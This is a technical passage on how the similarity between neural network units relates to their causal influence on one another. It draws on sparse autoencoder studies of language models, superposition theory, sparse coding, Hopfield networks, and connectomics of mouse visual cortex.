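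Averaging effects over inputs before comparing two units can hide their similarity, just as it can hide an effect. If two sources both raise a target on the same half of the inputs and lower it by the same amount on the other half, $E_{ij} = 1$, but both average effects are zero, so the cosine between them is undefined.

### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three ReLU units, A, B and C. A and B both receive $x_1$ with a weight of 1, and C receives $x_2$ with a weight of 1. In the next layer, A adds its activity to unit P, B subtracts its activity from P, and C adds its activity to unit Q. The output is P + Q, and constants keep P and Q above zero. The dataset contains four inputs: (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2).

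| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Signal correlation | 1 | −0.82 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine of read weights | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine of write weights | −1 | 0 |
| Similarity of effects on the output | −1 | 1 |

Units A and B respond identically but have opposite effects on the output. Units A and C are never active together and have no weights in common, but raising either one by 1 raises the output by 1.

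The "starts with S" and "short" features that Chanin and colleagues studied resemble A and C because they were active on different words but gave later layers the same information about the first letter.

### Do the measures agree in trained networks?

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested whether upstream measures, which compare what drives two units, produce the same groups of units as downstream measures, which compare what the units affect. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The networks differed in regularisation, which was either a penalty on large weights or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

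One upstream measure was the absolute covariance of two units' activities, which becomes the absolute signal correlation when normalised. The other compared how sensitive the units were to each pixel:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_x h_i \cdot \nabla_x h_j\big]\Big|$$

The gradient $\nabla_x h_i$ gives the rate at which unit $i$ changes with each pixel. For a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer, the gradient equals the read weights when the unit is on and zero when it is off. In that layer, the measure is therefore $|\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j|$ multiplied by the share of images on which both units are on, so it depends on both how similar their read weights are and how often they are active together.

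The downstream measures worked in the other direction. One compared the units' effects on the ten output scores $\mathbf{y}$, one for each digit:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \bigg|\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigg[\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial h_j}\bigg]\bigg|$$

The other measure used the second derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial h_i\,\partial h_j$, where $L$ is the error that training minimises. This derivative is large if changing one unit alters how much the other affects $L$. Lange and colleagues computed all four measures with and without normalisation, for eight in total.

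For each measure, Lange and colleagues divided a layer's units into groups whose members were more similar to one another than a chance model predicted, typically two to six groups per layer. They then scored how well the groupings matched, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Groupings from different upstream measures generally agreed well, as did those from different downstream measures. Upstream groupings agreed little with downstream ones, although the researchers had expected all the measures to be broadly consistent.

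In 500 untrained networks, the downstream measures already agreed with one another and differed from the upstream ones, so training did not create this mismatch. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. Agreement among the upstream measures emerged with training and was weak in networks with little regularisation. A strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced moderate agreement between the upstream measures and the unnormalised downstream ones.

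Every measure used absolute values, so units like A and B in the example would count as similar both upstream and downstream. Opposite effects therefore cannot explain the mismatch. But the experiment used one easy task and small networks. It also compared groupings, and two measures could produce different groups and still be somewhat correlated across individual pairs.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that single-token features, which respond mainly to one word and its variants, were more alike in direction than other features but almost never active together. Their write directions had an average cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 for other features, and their Jaccard overlap was below 0.001. Both average cosines are small, but random directions in the model's 768 dimensions would have an average cosine of 0, with single pairs typically deviating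 from it by only about 0.036. A plausible reason for the similarity is that the directions of single-token features lie close to the vectors that represent words in the model, which may share a common component.

### Does a similar direction mean a similar effect?

To find the dictionary feature for a known concept, researchers often choose the one whose write direction is closest to the concept's direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether the chosen feature responds to the concept, using a toy model whose true features were known. The model compressed 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and learned to represent 22 of them. Since 22 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 8 dimensions, some overlapped, an example of superposition.

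Bal trained two sparse autoencoders on the 8 numbers, each with 128 dictionary features. The well-trained one allowed 4 features to be active at a time, and the deliberately degraded one allowed 13. Bal matched each of the 22 true features to the write direction with the largest absolute cosine, and counted the match as successful if that value was 0.90 or more. Bal then presented each true feature alone, over 500 samples, and checked whether the matching dictionary feature became active. If the dictionary feature never did, ablating it could have no effect, so Bal called it causally inert.

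In the well-trained autoencoder, all 22 matches passed the threshold of 0.90, and 2 of them (9%) were inert. In the degraded one, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert. The paper's abstract describes this 77% as the share of inert features among those that passed the threshold, but it is the share among all 22 matches. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92. In a second run with exactly repeatable training, 18 matches passed in the degraded autoencoder, and 3 of those (17%) were inert. The well-trained autoencoder again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

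All five inert matches in the second run had the same cause. The toy model stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one dictionary feature per line, and the ReLU let that feature activate only at the positive end. Because the matching ignored the sign of the cosine, the same dictionary feature also counted as a match for the true feature at the negative end. The two inert matches in the well-trained autoencoder had absolute cosines above 0.999. A threshold on the signed cosine would have rejected all five.

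These dictionary features could still strongly affect the true feature's output. When Bal forced them on with the sign reversed, that output rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. An experimenter who only ablated them would have concluded that they had no influence.

Among the matches that became active, those with a higher cosine tended to have more specific effects. Bal measured specificity by dividing the drop in the true feature's output after ablation by the average change in the other outputs. The logarithm of this ratio correlated with the cosine at 0.86 in the well-trained autoencoder, but only 0.47 in the degraded one. These numbers come from a single training run of a toy model. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven met the threshold and one of those was inert, which is too few to estimate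 how often matches are inert in real models.

Even an active feature may not have one consistent effect to compare with another's. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each. They used three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the activations and records the change in the output scores of all the words in the vocabulary:

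$$\Delta_i = \text{scores}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\mathbf{v}_i) - \text{scores}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so they differ only in feature $i$. Hoang and colleagues then averaged the cosine between the output changes for every pair of contexts. An average near 1 means that removing the feature changes the output in nearly the same direction in every context. This compares a feature only with itself, but if the feature's effect varies between contexts, the similarity between that effect and any other feature's may vary too.

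One set of features was involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 changed the output in one consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Another set was selected for being active in almost every example of tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Of 239 selections, 3 had a consistent direction and 3 had effects confined to a few directions. The rest had diffuse effects or did not fit any category.

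Hoang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the copying features. A feature that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on the output differ even if it does the same job in both. The immediate change to the residual stream, $-f_i\mathbf{v}_i$, always points in the same direction, and later layers cause the variation. The cosine between two features' write directions is therefore fixed, but the similarity of their effects on the output can depend on the prompt. Effects on units closer to the source may be more consistent, but Hoang and colleagues measured only effects on the output.

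Two features that respond to the same word can also differ in how much they affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million features from autoencoders for six language models and ablated single-token features in seven full-depth combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the token's output score significantly more than ablating other features of similar activity. But the result depended on the autoencoder. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope autoencoders and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK autoencoders.

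Cho and colleagues also compared features for the same token in GemmaScope and BatchTopK, using 627 matched pairs from two Gemma models. Ablating the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more, with a moderate effect size of 0.36. The largest contrast involved a third family, LlamaScope. In a readout from the same layer, the token stayed within twice its original rank after 96% to 98% of LlamaScope ablations, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the Gemma-2 models. But they tested LlamaScope only on different base models, so this contrast may reflect the models as well as the autoencoders.

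### Measuring similarity independently of the connection

Suppose an experimenter finds that units excite the later units they correlate with. This could be a consequence of the connections alone. Let a source $s$ feed into a target

$$t = w s + n$$

where $w$ is the weight of the connection and $n$ is everything else the target receives. Suppose that $s$ and $n$ are independent, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the target stays above zero. The influence of raising the source by 1 is $w$, and the signal correlation is

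$$r_{st} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+1}}$$

A weight of +1 gives a correlation of 0.71, and a weight of −1 gives −0.71. Across many such pairs, influence and correlation would be closely related because both measure the same connection, even though the source and target otherwise respond to unrelated things.

In an artificial network, the experimenter can remove this overlap by fixing the source at its average value on every input, recording the target, and correlating the target's recorded values with the source's normal activity. In the example, the target then varies only with $n$, and the correlation is 0. If a correlation remains in a real network, the two units respond to similar things for some other reason, and whether the source excites or suppresses the target is then informative.

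Weights can cause the same problem. If a target reads directly from the space its source writes to, the strength of the connection is $\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j$, the dot product of the source's write weights and the target's read weights. Measuring similarity by the cosine between these two vectors would compare the connection with itself. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues deliberately used this cosine as an estimate of influence that takes little compute. The cosine between the two units' *read* weights does not include this dot product, so it can serve as an independent measure when both units read from the same space.

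Similarity of effects is also unsuitable for this purpose. If source $i$ affects the output only through target $j$, and all responses are linear, then $\mathbf{e}_i = w\,\mathbf{e}_j$. The cosine between the two effects is 1 when $w$ is positive (excitation) and −1 when it is negative (inhibition), so similar effects would always accompany excitation.

The way researchers select units can introduce the same circularity. For the ablations, Cho and colleagues identified single-token features by how closely their write directions matched a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. They then measured that token's output score. In models that use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, a feature chosen this way would tend to raise the token's score whatever activated it. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the single-token features with other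 features equally well aligned with an embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine combinations of layer and autoencoder they tested.

Similarity is measured independently of the connection between two units as long as the connection isn't used to calculate it. Training may still have shaped both, and the question is about that relation.

Chettih and Harvey measured tuning in separate blocks without stimulation, which kept errors in one measurement out of the other. But the neurons were still connected in those blocks, so their connections could have affected the signal correlations. A neuron that suppresses another tends to make their responses less alike, which would link suppression to low similarity. Chettih and Harvey found more suppression between similar neurons, so this effect cannot explain feature competition, though it could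 have produced a false sign of amplification.

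## Why wiring should tie influence to similarity

In a network with random weights, how strongly one unit influences another is unrelated to how similar they are. Trained networks and brains do not have random weights, and there are several theoretical reasons to expect a relation. Some imply a positive relation and others a negative one, because they assume different purposes for the connections.

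### A shared space for reading and writing

The calculation is shortest in a transformer. Suppose a source unit with activity $a$ writes along the direction $\mathbf{d}$, so that it adds $a\,\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream. A target unit in a later layer multiplies the stream by its read weights $\mathbf{e}$ and sums the results. The source contributes

$$a\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

to that sum. The number $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is the *virtual weight* between the two units. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. The result is a matrix with one virtual weight for each pair of units, and it exists even if many layers lie between them.

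If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the virtual weight is 0.5, so raising the source by 2 raises the target's sum by 1. At 90 degrees the source has no direct effect, and at larger angles it lowers the target's sum. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it, by an amount that depends on the input. This makes the direct effect larger or smaller but rarely changes its sign.

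So aligned directions excite. But the alignment is between what the source *writes* and what the target *reads*, while the similarity of two units' responses depends on what *both* read. To connect the two, let $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the source's read and write weights and $\mathbf{u}_j$ the target's read weights. The source's write weights split into a part along its own read weights and a remainder $\mathbf{r}_i$ perpendicular to them:

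$$\mathbf{v}_i = c_i\,\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{r}_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j = c_i\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j) + \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j$$

Under the first term, a source with a positive $c_i$ passes on what it has detected and so excites similar units, while a source with a negative $c_i$ writes the opposite of what it reads and so suppresses them.

Both kinds of unit seem to exist. Elhage and colleagues report that the input and output weights of some neurons have a very negative cosine similarity, and they suggest that these neurons delete information from the stream. They call this evidence a hint and note that such neurons may delete information only in some circumstances. A network needs a way to free space in the stream because whatever a neuron writes stays there until something cancels it. Space is limited because a feedforward layer typically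 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are about 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones.

The remainder $\mathbf{r}_i$ can matter more than the copied part, because language models learn to predict the next token rather than repeat the current one. The simplest path, which runs straight from the input token to the output scores, can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each token raises the score of its likely successors, which need not resemble it.

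### Interference from superposition

A virtual weight can also be an accident of limited space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Written out for one output, the network computes

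$$x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i (W_j\cdot W_i)\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Feature $i$ therefore disturbs the output for feature $j$ in proportion to the dot product of their directions. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, which in this report's terms is the influence of an input unit on an output unit that represents a different feature.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. When features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

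In an even pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two features further round at 144 degrees. If one feature is active at 1 and the bias is 0, the outputs are:

| Output for | Angle | Dot product | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active feature | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Each neighbour | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Each further feature | 144° | −0.809 | 0 |

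ReLU removes all the negative interference, which is much larger than the positive interference. The bias can remove the positive interference too. To bring the neighbours' outputs to zero and still recover the active feature at exactly 1, the network would need a bias of about −0.447 and directions about 1.2 times as long. But a feature active at 0.5 would then come out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 would disappear. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks learned a slight negative bias and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate.

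This also explains why superposition appears only with the ReLU. In a linear network, the penalty for interference is proportional to $(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$, which punishes both signs, and it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, if a single feature is active at 1, the penalty becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

which is zero whenever the interference is negative enough.

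Negative interference is harmless only when features appear alone. Suppose two features 144 degrees apart are both active at 1, again with no bias. Each cancels most of the other, so both come out at $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$. The feature between them receives 0.309 from each and comes out at 0.618, so the network's largest output is for a feature that is absent from the input. Such collisions are rare if features are sparse. With each of the five active 5% of the time, only about one in ten of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one.

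If two *neighbours* are active together, each comes out at 1.309, a much smaller error. So if features have to share a plane, those that tend to occur together should lie close to each other, and those that exclude each other should lie opposite.

In networks with two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that when three pairs of features always appeared together, the two features in each pair took adjacent directions, while features in pairs that never appeared together took opposite directions. But when there was enough room, features that appeared together took perpendicular directions, so they did not interfere. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular.

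Superposition thus predicts that units with correlated responses excite each other only when space is short. With more space, it predicts that they do not influence each other and that interference occurs between features that are rarely active together. It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. The single-token features that Cho and colleagues studied do not fit the prediction, since they were rarely active together but had slightly similar directions rather than opposite ones.

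Interference occurs in trained language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They then wrote out the about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, dictionary features and output scores.

Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the model's predictions, and the loss rose by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The size of a virtual weight did not reliably indicate how useful it was. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text helped the model predict Chinese characters, but the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words linked it to Arabic script and were useless or harmful.

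A large virtual weight may therefore connect two unrelated units, so researchers often discount weights between units that are never active on the same input. This interference would add noise and weaken any observed relation between influence and similarity.

### Competition in sparse coding

Sparse coding gives a reason for similar units to suppress each other. It describes an input $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of as few features as possible from a dictionary:

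$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$$

where each feature $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ is a vector of length 1 and $a_i$ is the activity of its unit. Rozell and colleagues designed a recurrent network, the locally competitive algorithm, that finds such a description. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$ and is active only by the amount that this state exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\tau\,\frac{du_i}{dt} = \boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - u_i - \sum_{j\neq i}(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)\,a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(u_i-\lambda,\,0)$$

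The first term drives the unit according to how well its feature matches the input, and the second makes its state decay. In the last term, every other active unit inhibits this one in proportion to the overlap of their features. Units with similar features therefore suppress each other, while units whose features have a negative overlap excite each other.

The inhibition must equal the overlap because each unit should respond only to the part of the input that the others have not yet explained. That part is $\mathbf{x} - \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\boldsymbol{\phi}_j$, and its match with $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ is

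$$\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - \sum_{j\neq i}(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)\,a_j$$

Suppose that two features overlap by 0.8 and the input is exactly feature 1. Without inhibition or a threshold, unit 1 has an activity of 1 and unit 2 an activity of 0.8. Adding up their features, weighted by these activities, gives a vector that contains 1.64 times as much of feature 1 as the input did, because both units represent the part that the features share. With inhibition and a threshold of 0.1, unit 1 settles at 0.9. The state of unit 2 is then $0.8 - 0.8\times 0.9 = 0.08$, which is below the threshold, so unit 2 stays inactive.

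This is the reasoning behind feature competition in the cortex, but only the direct effect of one unit on another is guaranteed to have the opposite sign to their overlap. Suppose three units A, B and C are active, with an overlap of 0.6 between A and B and between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. If an experimenter raises A by 1 and holds it there, A inhibits both B and C, but B also inhibits C. Once the network settles, B has fallen by about 0.66, which reduces its inhibition of C by about 0.39. A adds only 0.30 of inhibition, so C rises by about 0.09. Someone who measured only the total influence would conclude that A excites a unit similar to itself.

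Turner and colleagues describe suppression that serves a similar purpose in their small language model. One dictionary feature is active at line breaks in code, but only weakly at some other white space. Attention delivers about the same input to the feature in both cases, and the difference comes from negative virtual weights from the white-space tokens, which are the strongest negative weights the feature receives. Here the suppression runs forward from one layer to the next and keeps the feature from responding to inputs that resemble the ones it detects.

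### Completion in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores patterns and restores them from damaged copies. Each of its $N$ units is either +1 or −1. If $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of unit $i$ in stored pattern $\mu$, the usual learning rule sets the weight between two different units to

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

When each unit is +1 in half the patterns, the weight between two units is proportional to their covariance. If they agree in eight of ten patterns, the weight is $6/N$, and if they agree in two, it is $-6/N$. A unit that is on therefore pushes the units that are usually on with it to switch on too.

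The locally competitive algorithm is mathematically similar to the Hopfield network. Both have symmetric weights and settle into a state that minimises a quantity called the energy. In the locally competitive algorithm, which does sparse coding, similar units inhibit each other because the input is complete and a second unit with a similar feature is redundant. In a Hopfield network, similar units excite each other because part of the input may be missing or wrong, and the activity of one unit is evidence about what the damaged part should be.

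### Many routes in a recurrent network

The excitatory neurons of the visual cortex resemble a Hopfield network in their wiring, since similar ones connect more strongly, but Chettih and Harvey measured competition. Sadeh and Clopath worked out how both can be true. In a linear network with weights $W$ and external input $\mathbf{s}$, the activities settle where $\mathbf{r} = W\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}$. A small extra input $\delta\mathbf{s}$ therefore changes them by

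$$\delta\mathbf{r} = (1-W)^{-1}\,\delta\mathbf{s}, \qquad (1-W)^{-1} = 1 + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The term $W$ contains the direct connections, $W^2$ all routes of two steps, $W^3$ all routes of three, and so on. In a feedforward network no route returns to its start, so the series ends. With strong feedback the series may not converge, but the inverse still gives the change in activity as long as the network settles.

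Their smallest circuit has two excitatory groups, E1 and E2, and one inhibitory group, I. Excitatory connections onto excitatory groups have strength $J$, those onto the inhibitory group have strength $\alpha J$, and all inhibitory connections have strength $gJ$. The influence of E1 on E2 is

$$\psi = \frac{J + gJ^2(1-\alpha)}{1 + J(g-2) + 2J^2 g(\alpha-1)}$$

With $J = 0.5$ and $g = 2$, this simplifies to $1/\alpha - 1/2$. One unit of extra input to E1 then has these effects:

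| $\alpha$ | Change in E1 | Change in E2 | Change in I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +5/6 | −1/6 | +0.5 |

The direct connection from E1 to E2 is +0.5 in every row. When $\alpha = 3$, E2 gains about 0.42 through this connection but loses 0.5 to inhibition and another 0.08 because its own activity, which feeds back to it, has fallen. Sadeh and Clopath measure influence per unit of extra *input*, whereas the definition used here fixes the source's activity. Dividing their measure by the change in E1 converts it to the one used here. In this case, the result changes from $-1/6$ to $-0.2$, so the sign stays the same.

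Stronger inhibition alone is not enough to produce suppression. If $\alpha = 1$, raising $g$ from 2 to 10 reduces the influence from 0.5 to 0.1, but it never becomes negative. This is because the inhibitory group receives the same input as E2, so the two always change by the same amount, and inhibition cannot rise unless E2 rises too. For the influence to become negative when $g = 2$, excitatory cells must drive inhibitory cells more than $1 + 1/(2J)$ times as strongly as they drive one another. In the preprint of *Theory of Neuronal Perturbome* (2020), Sadeh and Clopath also point to three-step routes, in which inhibitory cells inhibit one another and so release their targets.

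This circuit has no measure of similarity, so Sadeh and Clopath also simulated 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons, each with its own receptive field, the pattern of light and dark it responds to best. The strength of every connection, excitatory or inhibitory, grew exponentially with the correlation between the two neurons' receptive fields. A connection between neurons with identical fields was about 7.4 times as strong as one between neurons with uncorrelated fields.

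When they perturbed single excitatory neurons, influence varied with signal correlation as described earlier. Suppression grew with similarity at moderate correlations, but influence became excitatory at very high ones.

The routes between neurons explain how influence varies with similarity. Direct connections only excite, and they are strongest between similar neurons. Suppression comes from two-step routes, which run from an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one and on to another excitatory neuron. These routes reach less similar neurons because each step can go to a cell that differs somewhat from the last. If connection strength falls off with the difference in tuning as a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the strength of the two-step route falls off as a wider curve, of width $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Subtracting a wide curve with a peak of 0.8 from a narrow one with a peak of 1 gives +0.2 for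 identical tuning, −0.16 at a difference of $2\sigma$ and nearly 0 at $4\sigma$.

In the simulations, three-step routes again favoured excitation between similar neurons, but too weakly to undo the suppression at moderate similarity. The timing fitted this account, since the excitation of very similar neurons appeared almost at once and the suppression built up later.

The result required strong, selective inhibition. Competition did not appear when inhibition ignored similarity, or when inhibition was stronger but the connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells were not. Reducing the inhibitory cells to a realistic 20% of the population changed the curve, but Sadeh and Clopath restored it by strengthening the remaining ones. When they made the connections between excitatory cells sparse, connected pairs mostly excited each other and the suppression appeared mainly between unconnected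 pairs. An experiment that happened to sample connected pairs would therefore overestimate amplification.

In these simulations, competition also helped a decoder identify natural images. The decoder identified them more accurately from networks with strong, selective inhibition than from the raw input, and less accurately from networks in which excitatory cells drove inhibitory cells weakly.

### Why similarity does not fix the sign

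Suppose two units have features that overlap by 0.6. In a transformer, if the source unit is in an earlier layer than the target and passes on its feature at full strength, its direct effect on the target is +0.6. In the locally competitive algorithm, the direct effect is −0.6. In a circuit like Sadeh and Clopath's, the total effect could be positive or negative, depending on how strongly the excitatory cells drive the inhibitory ones.

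The sign also doesn't reveal the mechanism. Similar units would suppress each other in a network that does sparse coding, in one whose units erase what they read, and in one whose similar units excite each other directly but share strong inhibition. Measuring direct and total effects separately would distinguish the third case, because it is the only one in which the direct effect is positive. If the relation is nonlinear, as in Sadeh and Clopath's simulations, a single regression coefficient depends on which pairs the experimenter sampled. Most randomly chosen pairs are not very similar, so the coefficient mainly reflects those pairs and can miss a reversal among the few that are nearly identical.

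## Recurrent networks: what training does to connections between similar units

Theory allows similar units to either excite or inhibit each other, so the sign of the influence in a particular network depends on the connections it has learned. The clearest evidence from recurrent networks is about direct connections. Units with similar responses tend to excite each other directly, both in the mouse cortex and in several artificial networks that learned their weights from scratch. Fewer experiments test whether they also excite each other once the signal has travelled through the rest of the network.

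### Wiring in the mouse cortex

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey et al., 2025) compares what neurons respond to with how they connect, across about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The team behind the dataset first recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and traced the cells. People checked the outgoing fibres of 148 neurons by hand. These fibres connected to 4,811 neurons whose responses were also known.

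Ding and colleagues measured similarity with a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. They calculated signal correlations from its predictions for 250 new ten-second video clips. Correlations calculated directly from the recordings led to the same conclusions.

Two neurons can form a synapse only where the axon of one (its outgoing fibre) passes close to a dendrite of the other (a branch that receives input), so similar neurons might connect more often just because they grow in the same places. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's partners with two control groups: neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close. The average signal correlation was highest for the partners, lower for the first control group and lowest for the second. This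 order held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in either direction between them.

The digital twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. Among neurons close enough to connect, however, a higher rate of synapses was generally associated with similarity in what they respond to, which is the sense of feature similarity used so far, and not with similarity in location.

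The effects are small. Among 6,608 connected pairs, signal correlation and synapse size had a correlation of only r = 0.032, so either one accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the other. The paper reports a P value of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ for this relation, but a correlation of 0.032 in a sample of this size would have a P value near 0.009. Reaching the published P value would take a correlation of about 0.12, which would still account for little more than 1% of the variation. The similarity of two neurons therefore predicts almost nothing about the strength of a particular synapse between them, although the tendency is clear across thousands of pairs.

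Some of this weakness may come from incomplete tracing. In the typical fully checked neuron, the tracers lost the fibre at 43% of the axon's endings inside the imaged volume. Some "unconnected" controls must therefore really be partners, which would make the measured difference too small.

The map covers connections between excitatory neurons only, so it leaves out the inhibitory cells that must carry the suppression Chettih and Harvey measured.

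### A network trained to recognise digits

To see whether ordinary training produces the same wiring, Ding and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network received the same image for 20 time steps, and a final layer read the digit from the activity at the last step. Its units apply the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps activity between −1 and 1. The design included no explicit rule for connecting similar units, such as the learning rule of a Hopfield network.

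Ding and colleagues counted two units as connected if the weight between them was above 0.01, a threshold that 35% of weights exceeded. Under this definition a strong negative weight counts as no connection, so a rise in "connection probability" means that direct excitation above the threshold has become more common.

Training made similar units more likely to be connected. The effect was about as weak as in the mouse. Units that received input from the same source also came to resemble one another more than the pairwise rule alone would predict, as Ding and colleagues had found in the cortex.

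A single connection is too weak to have created the similarity. If the rest of a unit's input varies as much as the source does, a weight of 0.01 produces a correlation of about 0.01. But training adjusts all the weights at once, and many small connections among a group of units could together make their responses more alike. The result does not show whether similar responses led to the connections or the connections led to similar responses.

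Ding and colleagues then tested whether the network's performance depends on these connections. They selected the weights above 0.01 that joined units with a signal correlation above 0.2. About 10.5% of all weights qualified, which is roughly three in ten of the connections. They set growing numbers of these weights, chosen at random, to zero. Removing these like-to-like connections reduced accuracy on test images more than removing random connections of the same strength. The paper plots the accuracies but does not state them as numbers. The findings held with other thresholds, across a fourfold range in the number of units, time steps and batch size, and with images of clothing instead of digits.

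Ding and colleagues suggest that like-to-like connections push the network towards similar states for similar images, as in a Hopfield network but more gently. A simpler effect could also contribute: inputs that resemble the target unit are likely to resemble one another too, so removing them takes away a larger signal than removing less similar inputs with equally strong weights. For example, suppose a unit loses 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02 and an activity whose standard deviation is 0.5. The missing signal has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the inputs vary independently, because their variations mostly cancel, and about 0.46 if each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.2.

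Ding and colleagues changed weights and recorded accuracy. They did not set one unit to a new value and record the others, so their results do not measure influence. Over 20 time steps, a change in one unit can reach another along many routes, including through the negative weights that their definition leaves out. The small circuit of Sadeh and Clopath shows that one unit can have a negative total effect on another despite a positive direct connection.

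### Networks that predict what comes next

Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,592 ReLU units to predict the next frame of nature films, 40 milliseconds ahead (*Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, 2025). As in the brain, each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. In this network, 90% of the units were excitatory and 10% inhibitory, and a penalty on large weights kept most connections weak.

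This separation shows which kinds of connection depend on similarity, which the digit network could not show. The tests here concern units that respond to nearby parts of the image, and units count as similar when they prefer edges at similar angles.

| Connection | Is it more likely between similar units? |
|---|---|
| Excitatory to excitatory | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Excitatory to inhibitory | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
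| Inhibitory to excitatory | No significant trend (p = 0.10) |
| Inhibitory to inhibitory | No significant trend (p = 0.61) |

Excitatory units thus connect preferentially to similar units, and inhibitory units largely do not. In Sadeh and Clopath's simulations, competition disappeared when inhibition did not depend on similarity. If the same holds here, raising the activity of one excitatory unit should favour similar units over dissimilar ones, the opposite of what happens in the mouse. This study did not test that prediction, because it measured how interventions affected the quality of the network's forecasts, not the activity of other units.

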